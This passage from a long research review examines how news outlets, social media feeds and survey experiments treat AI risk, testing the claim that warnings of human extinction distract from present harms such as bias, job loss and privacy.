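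A third of the sources also came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release gives this as a third of articles, but Silicon Republic and the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* both give it as a third of unique sources, counting each source once however often journalists quoted it. An article that quotes one executive and three professors, all new to the sample, would raise the share of articles with an industry source but lower industry's share of unique sources.

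Critics often say that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the debate. In Britain, executives were already the most quoted group in 2018, five years before the 2023 statements. Journalists mostly quoted them about products, so if anything was crowding out present harms then, it was product promotion. Brennen and colleagues objected that the coverage presented AI as the answer to public problems and seldom acknowledged debates about its effects.

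Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched issues of five large American dailies from January 2009 to September 2018 for "artificial intelligence". They report 2,485 articles, although their totals for the individual papers add up to 2,211, and well over half came from the *New York Times*. Three graduate students coded a sample of 399 articles. The main topic was business in 143, threats in 34 and ethics in 25. Almost two-thirds of the sampled articles cited someone from a company, and fewer than a third cited a scientist.

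The risks discussed most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and loss of privacy. Chuan and colleagues also scored how specific each discussion was. Journalists wrote about misuse, jobs and privacy in more detail than about any of the benefits, but they were vague about threats to human existence and about AI running out of control. One would expect this, since journalists can interview victims of some harms but other harms haven't happened.

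The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018, or from 10 articles to 38 in the coded sample. The increase is large, but with so few articles it is less certain than the percentages make it look. The share touching on threats also reached a record in 2018. Ethics and threats, which are rivals in the zero-sum view, therefore rose together in a year when AI coverage as a whole was growing.

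Alarm can also fade without a rival risk replacing it. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tracked the shares of AI articles that used each of four frames. A "Killer Robots" frame was at one point almost as common as one about international competition, but later became the rarest of the four. Stories about danger partly gave way to stories about money, with an "Economic Gold Rush" frame that peaked in 2018 and then settled in second place.

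### Coverage after ChatGPT

The number of news articles about AI grew more than sixfold after ChatGPT's release, and a larger share of them mentioned danger. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation each sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of AI articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 percent before the release to 44.8 percent after it. Combined with the growth in coverage, this works out to roughly 50 such articles a month before and 375 after. The label for warnings became three times as common relative to the other labels.

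Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The first reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones; the second reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The second contributor was sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI, which roughly doubled in number.

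The readers' figures allow a rough comparison of vague alarm and specific complaints. With the unspecified threats subtracted, sentences in which AI posed a more definite danger grew from 22 to 36 percent of the danger-related sentences for the first reader, and from 15 to 37 percent for the second. Vague alarm and specific complaints therefore both grew in number and as a share of the coverage. They displaced neutral or favourable mentions, such as sentences in which AI protected people from some other danger.

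This is the best evidence on crowding out from any of the counts, but the collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. It covers the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but misses nearly all of the argument that followed. An unspecified threat also isn't necessarily about extinction, since a sentence about "the dangers of AI" could refer to almost anything.

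Allaham and colleagues cover the later period, up to October 2024. Of the articles on harm they studied, 50.6 percent dealt with what they call societal risks, mainly lost jobs and deception, and 32.9 percent with legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination appeared in 13 percent and privacy in 13.6 percent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. Environmental damage, which critics of the extinction warnings often mention, came last at 1.86 percent. An article could fall into several categories, so the shares do not add up to 100 percent.

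*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted a smaller collection of articles with a different list of risks, and the result shows how much the choice of list can affect the counts. The collection had 12,385 articles on harm from six countries, and it covered the same months and used the same index and language model. The new list came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists. It has no category for existential risk, only a wider one for "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 20 percent of the American articles fell into it. Anyone who took that category to mean extinction would conclude that extinction got almost three times as much coverage as the first study found.

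The wider category mixed very different complaints. Articles in left-leaning American outlets were, in effect, about chatbots with weak safeguards, while those in right-leaning outlets were about AI wiping out humankind. "Discrimination and toxicity" was just as mixed. It was most common in right-leaning outlets, at 36.1 percent of their articles on harm against 24.9 percent in left-leaning ones, but much of the right-leaning coverage concerned bias against conservatives or an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A total for "bias" includes all of these, so Gebru or Buolamwini would probably not accept it as a measure of attention to the harms they study.

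Right-leaning outlets also gave existential risk somewhat more space in the worldwide study, 9.1 percent of articles on harm compared with 6.8 percent in left-leaning outlets. The gap is fairly small, and I suspect many readers of the online argument would have expected left-leaning outlets to give it more.

### The four narratives

Most of these category lists sort articles by type of harm. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors proposed sorting them by the argument they make, in an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists their four narratives:

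- Existential risk: future AI could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results.
- Effective accelerationism: development should be fast, because the benefits of solving global problems outweigh risks that are minimal.
- Real, immediate societal risks: deepfakes, environmental damage and other current threats deserve the attention that now goes to speculation.
- Balanced risks: governments should deal with immediate and existential risks together.

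*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes Gilardi and his colleagues as having examined the volume and tone of AI news and then proposed four narratives. These are more useful for testing the distraction claim than a list of harms, because the fourth covers people who refuse to choose between existential risk and present harms. If existential risk were crowding out present harms, the first narrative, about existential risk, should grow while the third, about present harms, shrinks. If concern spreads from one risk to another, the fourth should grow. Testing this would still require counting the articles that fit each narrative, month by month.

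According to the Hertie School, where one of the co-authors works, the article warns that dominant narratives can skew policy agendas and research priorities, often at the expense of less publicised concerns. This is a general form of the distraction claim, since it applies to whichever narrative is dominant. The article calls for independent research into the effects.

Anthis and colleagues used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by subject, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One of the three main debates they found was about morality, particularly whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Like the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist", that debate has no obvious place for someone whose main complaint is about how companies use AI today.

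### Whether coverage of present harms fell

According to the available counts, the number of articles about present harms rose steeply in the six months after ChatGPT's release, even as talk of extinction grew. Their share of AI coverage is harder to judge. In the three studies that tracked both kinds of danger over time (Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Ryazanov and colleagues), both took up a growing share of AI coverage during the periods of greatest alarm. But none of these studies covers the months after June 2023, when accusations of distraction were loudest.

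The worldwide figures from Allaham and colleagues put a rough limit on how much coverage of present harms could have been lost to coverage of existential risk. They found about 1,180 articles on existential risk over 34 months, out of 16,312 on harms of any kind. If each of the 1,180 had replaced an article about a present harm, and none of them discussed present harms, then without them there would have been 1,180 more articles about present harms on top of about 15,130, an increase of about 8 percent. The real loss was probably smaller, since many articles about extinction also quote critics who talk about bias or jobs, and others must have replaced stories unrelated to AI.

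The calculation averages over 34 months, which could hide a much larger loss in May and June 2023. Allaham and colleagues pooled the whole period, so their totals can't show whether this happened. The calculation also treats all articles as equal, but a warning from Hinton at the top of a news site may displace more than one short item about a hiring tool. None of these studies weights articles by where editors placed them.

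Articles about the quarrel also complicate the counts, because they mention both kinds of risk. As the two groups argued more in public, counts of articles mentioning present harms would rise, even if every extra mention came in a sentence about what Hinton had left out. That rise would look like evidence against crowding out.

A better test would follow a fixed set of outlets every week from 2022 onwards, separately counting articles that mention extinction, several named harms, or both, and recording how much those outlets published in total. The researcher could then check whether articles about, say, facial recognition dropped below their earlier trend in the weeks after the statements of 22 March and 30 May 2023. There would still be some doubt about what the trend would have been without the statements, but a large effect ought to be visible.

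### Counts for 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that present uses and harms still make up most of the coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The general caution is a change from British coverage in 2018, or at least a difference between elite newspapers and the rest.

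The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found that mainstream coverage of generative AI was mostly positive in tone and stressed economic growth and innovation. Negative coverage dealt with ethics and security. The JRC found more alarm in unverified sources, but its examples are lost jobs and geopolitical threats, not extinction.

Journalists often say little about AI's risks, even where it could plainly hurt people now. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared news with press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit on the use of language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. Discussion across these channels was generally positive and became more so. When risks came up, they were mostly about wrong information, and explanations of why language models produce it were rare. The limited attention to risk probably has more to do with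 enthusiasm for new medical tools than with warnings about superintelligence.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, covers the most recent period of any of the counts. It analyzes 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, or about 1,700 a month. Headlines are easy to collect and are all that many people read, but they don't show what the rest of an article says about other risks.

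No count has come to light for September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post put extinction back in the news, so there is no figure for how much coverage rose that month or for any decline by November. Journalists and critics described a surge, and they may well have been right, but impressions formed during heavy coverage are a poor measure of how much there was.

A researcher could count the coverage in those months fairly quickly with GDELT or with Media Cloud, a database that the Columbia Journalism Review used to measure early coverage of ChatGPT. The count would have to start before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 to separate coverage of the attack from coverage of the resignation. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count reprints. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, almost a third of the articles they had retrieved. That makes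 sense for studying what journalists choose to write, but a count of what the public could have seen should probably keep the copies, because a wire story on a hundred sites reaches far more people than a story on one.

### From articles to readers

Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a proxy for public opinion because no other archive they knew of went back as far. Chuan and colleagues were more careful and said they did not assume that coverage causes opinion. Their caution seems right, since an article in a database may have had many readers or very few, and some may have read only the headline. People might also keep worrying about biased software after reporters have moved on to human extinction, just as they kept worrying about climate change when coverage of it fell during the pandemic.

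A count of articles also doesn't show whether readers believed them. To learn that, researchers have to ask readers, or give different articles to different people and compare their answers.

The number of articles is an even weaker guide to what people do after the coverage appears. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the problems with COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A count gives an investigation like that the same weight as a rewritten press release about a product with AI in it.

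## Posts and videos about AI risk, and how feeds rank them

Anyone can post about AI on social media, but software selects most of what each person sees. A feed can show one post to millions of people and another to almost nobody, so a count of posts measures what people write, which may be far from what people read. Researchers have studied posts about AI and how feeds work, but rarely together, and the best experiments on feeds concern party politics.

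### What people post about AI risk

The largest collection of posts, built by Anthis and colleagues, contains 1,391,195 tweets mentioning AI or related terms, all from Verified accounts, from January 2018 to 20 April 2023. For most of that period, the Verified badge went to people and organisations of public interest, such as journalists, politicians and companies. The researchers used software to group words by meaning, separately for the tweets and for 371,312 newspaper articles. The Twitter topics they list include a separate one for existential risk, with words like "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest newspaper topic mixes "doomsday" with campaigns against autonomous weapons. Bias has a topic in both collections.

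So people were discussing both subjects on Twitter before the public dispute began. The collection offers little evidence about the dispute, because it ends about four weeks after the pause letter and before Hinton left Google. The search terms were also broad, including "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle", so many of the tweets must have had nothing to do with danger.

In the 57 interviews, professionals who talked about morality tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks, and seldom a mix. One of them, Sergio, said he stopped listening completely when he heard words like "catastrophic". Anthis and colleagues suspect that messages also lose their policy conclusions as they spread. Somebody writes that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry, but investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Sam Altman,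 the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. If Anthis and colleagues are right, attention to existential risk can work against the people who sought it without drawing attention away from present harms. They did not measure this, and they say that their methods cannot support strong causal claims.

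Zhou and colleagues compared how five channels discussed language models in health. Their study is the best source on video and on the two years after ChatGPT's release. They used a language model to label the kinds of risk mentioned in each of 21,773 items.

| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Explain how a language model produces text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | under 3% |
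| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 1.1% |

Risks to the quality of information, such as invented citations or bad medical advice, came up in 78.9 percent of news items and 76.1 percent of YouTube videos. TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks of every kind less often. Only 3.3 percent of TikTok videos and 6.2 percent of Reddit posts mentioned that chatbots might damage the human side of care, although therapy was among the most discussed uses on both platforms (26.5 and 30.7 percent).

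Length explains part of this gap. The typical YouTube transcript is fourteen times as long as the typical TikTok one, so it has far more room for caveats. Zhou and colleagues also collected only original posts from Reddit, leaving out the replies, where warnings often appear.

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit communities where people already worry about AI. r/AIDangers leans towards large-scale and existential threats, and in r/ChatbotAddiction people describe using chatbots compulsively. A language model assigned each post one main theme out of fourteen. The most common was addiction and dependency, at 14.9 percent of posts, followed by relapse and recovery at 12.9 percent and alignment and existential risk at 12.3 percent. Economic and social disruption accounted for 8.6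 percent, misinformation and deepfakes for 3.6 percent, and privacy for 1.7 percent.

Zhu and colleagues pooled two communities with different purposes, so these figures don't show how common each worry about AI is across Reddit. A larger share of posts from r/AIDangers would have moved existential risk up the list. They also report 2,428 posts, but the counts in their table of themes add up to 1,185, and they don't explain the difference. Because each post could have only one theme, a post expressing fear of both losing a job to AI and being killed by it would count toward only one of those fears.

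Individual posts show more about how the fears fit together. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk, and panicked about dying young. Others, whose posts fell in the same category of "autonomy and sense of control", asked whether their embarrassing chats would ever be deleted from a company's servers. Posts about control and technical risk expressed the most fear, while posts about dependency expressed the most sadness and disgust. People seem to move between distant and immediate dangers without treating them as competing concerns, at least in communities where nobody is competing for research funding.

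### Whether the two groups of researchers cooperate

The rivalry is easier to find among researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who describe four ways AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with one another: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Only confrontation is engaging to read on X, which may be why outsiders know it best. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that the split is a false binary, but that believing in it still affects whether people trust each other enough to work together.

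Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the gap between the two fields by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept 6,442 about safety or ethics. They used keywords to label each paper as safety only (2,874), ethics only (2,959) or both (609). They counted authors as pure safety or pure ethics if all their papers fell on one side, and as mixed otherwise.

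Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one group. If pure authors had picked partners regardless of field, the share would have been about half, since the two groups are of similar size, so the divide is real. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers are mixed, and the headline figure seems to leave them out. The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) produce an overall 83.1 percent only if every author in the calculation is on one side or the other. The headline figure therefore probably describes the less mixed half of the field. However, a safety paper that mentions fairness once may count as mixed, which would make bridging look more common than it is.

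They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths from one group to the other. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, since a few professors co-author a great many papers. The distance between researchers in the two fields is better evidence of a gap. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

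Co-authorship data can't show how hostile people are to each other, because two people who never write together may either admire or attack each other's work. Nobody appears to have published a full map of who follows, cites or attacks whom on X. One analysis covers 10,000 posts attacking AI safety groups, but it can't show how common such attacks are because it includes only attacks. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) applies network and sentiment analysis to three months of tweets around an open letter on AI, and tracks the words "risk", "danger" and "harm". Those words don't separate Buolamwini's group from Hinton's, since both people could use all three.

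### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking means ordering a feed by how likely each post is to draw clicks, replies or shares. Twitter published much of its ranking code in the spring of 2023, which makes it the easiest example to follow. Each time somebody opened the main feed, the system did roughly this:

1. It gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, around half from accounts the person followed and half from other accounts that similar users liked.
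2. For each candidate, a model estimated the probability of ten reactions by this particular person. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, these included retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.
3. It multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results to get a score.
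4. It sorted the posts by score, removed some (from blocked accounts, for instance), spread out posts by the same author and slotted in advertisements.

The score in step 3 is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

where p₁ is the estimated probability of the first reaction and w₁ is its weight. Twitter's published weights for April 2023 gave 0.5 to a like, 1 to a retweet and 13.5 to a reply. Negative feedback, such as a block or a request to see less of this, had a weight of −74. The table applies four of the weights to two imaginary posts, with invented probabilities.

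| Reaction | Weight | Thread on biased hiring software | Joke insulting "doomers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Score | | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The thread gets twice as many likes and retweets, yet the insult scores almost three times as high because people reply to it. Nothing in the formula refers to anger, AI or politics. How well a quarrel does in such a feed also depends on whether the people it irritates argue back or mute it. If the chance of negative feedback, such as muting, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, the insult's score falls to 0.05 and the thread ranks higher.

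These weights are old. In January 2026, X released newer code in which a model related to its chatbot Grok predicts the reactions. X left out the numerical weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for today's feed.

### Experiments on what ranking does

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

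The ranked tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets in the chronological feed typically differ from one another). Sadness was higher by 0.22, anxiety by 0.23, and hostility towards the other political side by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about that side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them, which counts against the usual defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want.

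The ranked feed both adds strangers' posts and favours popular ones, so we can't tell from the averages which of these caused the anger. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's politics.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how much hostile political content people saw. They measured the effect on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing group rather than disagreement about policy. *Science* published a version of the work in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed an extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight signs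 of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next week, it moved the hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after the intervention.

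| Change to the feed | People | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree effect, on a hundred-degree scale, with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The intervals for both effects come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The effects do point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which gives it some support. Anger and sadness also moved by four or five points out of a hundred while people were scrolling, but those changes were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

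Moving the hostile posts down had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones, though political posts of all kinds drew more than other posts. These results complicate the popular account that platforms promote outrage because it is profitable. Ranking may spread hostility mostly by promoting political posts in general.

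*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments on X. In 2023 the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several questions. For example, they became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. People who moved the other way did not shift back, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the ranking was turned off.

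Gauthier and colleagues switched off ranking and found no significant effect on affective polarisation. This may not contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only hostile posts, because switching off ranking changes the whole feed and the changes may cancel out. Moving only hostile posts is a stronger test of whether those posts matter, but it shows less about what a platform's actual ranking does.

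### Moral and emotional words

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed" or "evil", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

The finding became famous, but it did not hold up consistently when Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, tried the same model on other Twitter data. They also built a deliberately silly model that predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and it did about as well. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a new replication and a pooled analysis, in which the effect remained but was smaller, at a little over 10 percent per word.

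The average effect seems small, and the evidence for it is only correlational. People who use angry words may have angry followers who might have retweeted them anyway.

### Applying this to posts about AI

None of these experiments examined posts about AI risk. Milli and colleagues collected their tweets the month before GPT-4 came out, when few people were arguing about extinction. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings between Democrats and Republicans, and Gauthier and colleagues asked about Donald Trump and Ukraine. Brady and colleagues chose three subjects that had divided Americans for decades. The claim that X's feed amplifies arguments about AI is therefore an inference.

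Engagement ranking plausibly amplifies the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety camps, because posts in which one camp mocks the other are angry and invite replies, and ranking appears to reward both. That gives some support to the complaint that the argument pushes out quieter work, since a summary of a bill on AI audits is likely to rank low whichever risk the bill addresses. But the hostility that ranking stirs up may depend on people identifying with a group. Party loyalty is part of many Americans' identity, but very few people think of themselves as belonging to AI ethics or AI safety.

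The experiments give much less guidance on which risk would rank higher. Ranking favoured anxious tweets, which might help warnings of extinction, but posts about deepfakes of schoolgirls make people anxious too. If moral and emotional words help at all, they could favour the critics, because Bender's tweet about "AI bros" and data theft is full of blame, while the extinction statement is dry and formal and accuses nobody.

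Researchers already have most of the tools to settle this. They could collect ranked and chronological feeds from the same users, as Milli and colleagues did, label the posts about extinction, present harms and the argument over the two, and see which kinds the ranking moves up. They would need many more users than that study had, because AI risk fills only a small part of most people's feeds. A browser extension that reranks feeds could then remove posts about extinction for a week and record whether people saw and read more about bias or about unrelated subjects.

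### Creators and influencers who are paid

Money also affects what people see. Feeds usually rank a funded video like any other, and the video benefits from the trust its maker has built up. It can keep getting views long after the payment.

Groups worried about existential risk have funded many videos. The Future of Life Institute runs a programme that funds online creators. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. The channel's film about a scenario of rapid AI progress drew millions of views in 2025.

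In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen try to measure what money spent on AI safety videos buys. They multiply the minutes people spent watching a channel by three weights: how valuable the audience is, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what they think viewers should learn about AI safety. They then divide the result, which they call quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, by the cost.

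In an invented example, a channel that costs $100,000 and gets a million views of five minutes each provides 50 viewer-minutes per dollar. With weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the adjusted figure is 25. Someone who thinks the audience is ordinary and the message half as useful would use 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and get 6.25, a quarter as much. The three weights are judgements, and they can change the ranking of channels as easily as the viewing figures can. Chen has an interest in the result because he also runs Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, but anyone can use different weights.

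The method counts each minute watched as a benefit, whether or not the viewer believes any of it. It also leaves out what the viewer would otherwise have watched, which the distraction claim depends on.

The AI industry's allies have started paying for attention too. Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the fund, announced a $10 million advertising campaign that November. In 2026 *Wired* reported that Build American AI was also paying lifestyle influencers to praise American AI or warn about China's.

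When a mother films her morning routine and adds that America must beat China in AI, her video competes with posts about extinction and posts about bias for limited space in feeds. The dispute over attention is usually between people concerned with those two risks, but influencer campaigns could draw attention away from both. Nobody has published comparable figures for the reach of the two kinds of campaign, so it isn't possible to say which reached more people for the money spent.

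### What platform data miss

Most people on social media read and hardly ever post. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that a quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets by American adults, so a study of those tweets mainly covers that quarter. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about Reddit, where people who stop using a chatbot without posting about it go uncounted and the most distressed may write the most. This is a serious gap in measuring attention, because people pay attention largely by reading.

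Researchers, campaigners and company staff do much of their talking in closed Slack channels, Discord servers and WhatsApp chats, so public posts show only part of the conversation. Those posts could exaggerate the hostility between the two sides if people quarrel in front of an audience and cooperate in private, or hide it if the worst remarks never leave a group chat.

Automated accounts inflate the counts with posts that don't express anyone's views. Language models have made these accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, since they no longer repeat the same sentence. Anthis and colleagues restricted their main analysis to Verified accounts partly to get genuine contributions. They found similar topics but more noise in unverified tweets. Their data end just as Twitter was starting to sell the badge to anyone, so the same filter would be much less effective today.

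Access to data has also worsened just as the subject became interesting. In 2023 Twitter closed the free service that Anthis and colleagues had used, so their collection of tweets ends in April of that year. Zhou and colleagues lost access to TikTok data after 18 August 2024 because of an error in the company's research service, which TikTok had still not fixed when they revised their paper. Research on the dispute since then has leaned towards platforms that are easier to collect from, especially Reddit, although much of the argument takes place on X.

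Browser extensions avoid some of these problems because they record what people see, whether or not they post. They require consent, and their samples favour people who are willing to install research software for payment. They also work only on computers. Piccardi and colleagues had to ask participants to use X only through its website during the study, but most people come across arguments about AI on their phones.

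## Survey experiments on warnings of catastrophe

Experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds, because researchers choose at random who reads it. If half of a large group reads about human extinction and the other half doesn't, any difference in their later answers that is too large to be chance should be due to the reading.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments of this kind to test the claim that existential risk displaces present harms. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and Gilardi also helped to write the list of four narratives about generative AI. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research:

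- Study 1, on 1 February 2024: 3,000 Americans
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024: 4,800 Americans

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with a short text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. All the headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

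Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The published results concern three ratings:

- Capability: how likely it is that AI will "cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the problem would be if it did occur.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

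The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, apparently compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi report the size of each change and its P value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The intervals are approximations calculated from those two figures. Where the P value rounds to zero, the true interval lies within the range shown.

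| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Present harms, capability | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | under 0.01 |
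| Present harms, capability | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Present harms, capability | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Present harms, likelihood | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Present harms, likelihood | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Present harms, impact | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Present harms, impact | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

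The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

### What would have counted as distraction

If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate the impact of those harms lower than the control group does. In Study 2, their average rating out of 10 was 0.42 points lower, but after adjustment the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. In the larger Study 3, their average was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, and the interval around that estimate rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

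The results of the two studies differ by 0.53 points, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each type, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is small on a ten-point scale.

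The readers in Study 2 also rated present harms 0.36 points more likely. If the control group's average likelihood rating was also 7, likelihood multiplied by impact would fall from 49 to 48.4, so the readers' overall concern would hardly have changed.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are increases. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fair summary. The title of their article makes a stronger claim, which the result on impact in Study 2 does not fully support.

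A critic might instead define distraction as present harms losing priority relative to existential risks. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating by 0.28 for existential risks and by 0.18 for present harms, a difference of 0.10 in favour of existential risks. In Study 3, present harms were still rated clearly higher than existential risks on both capability and likelihood.

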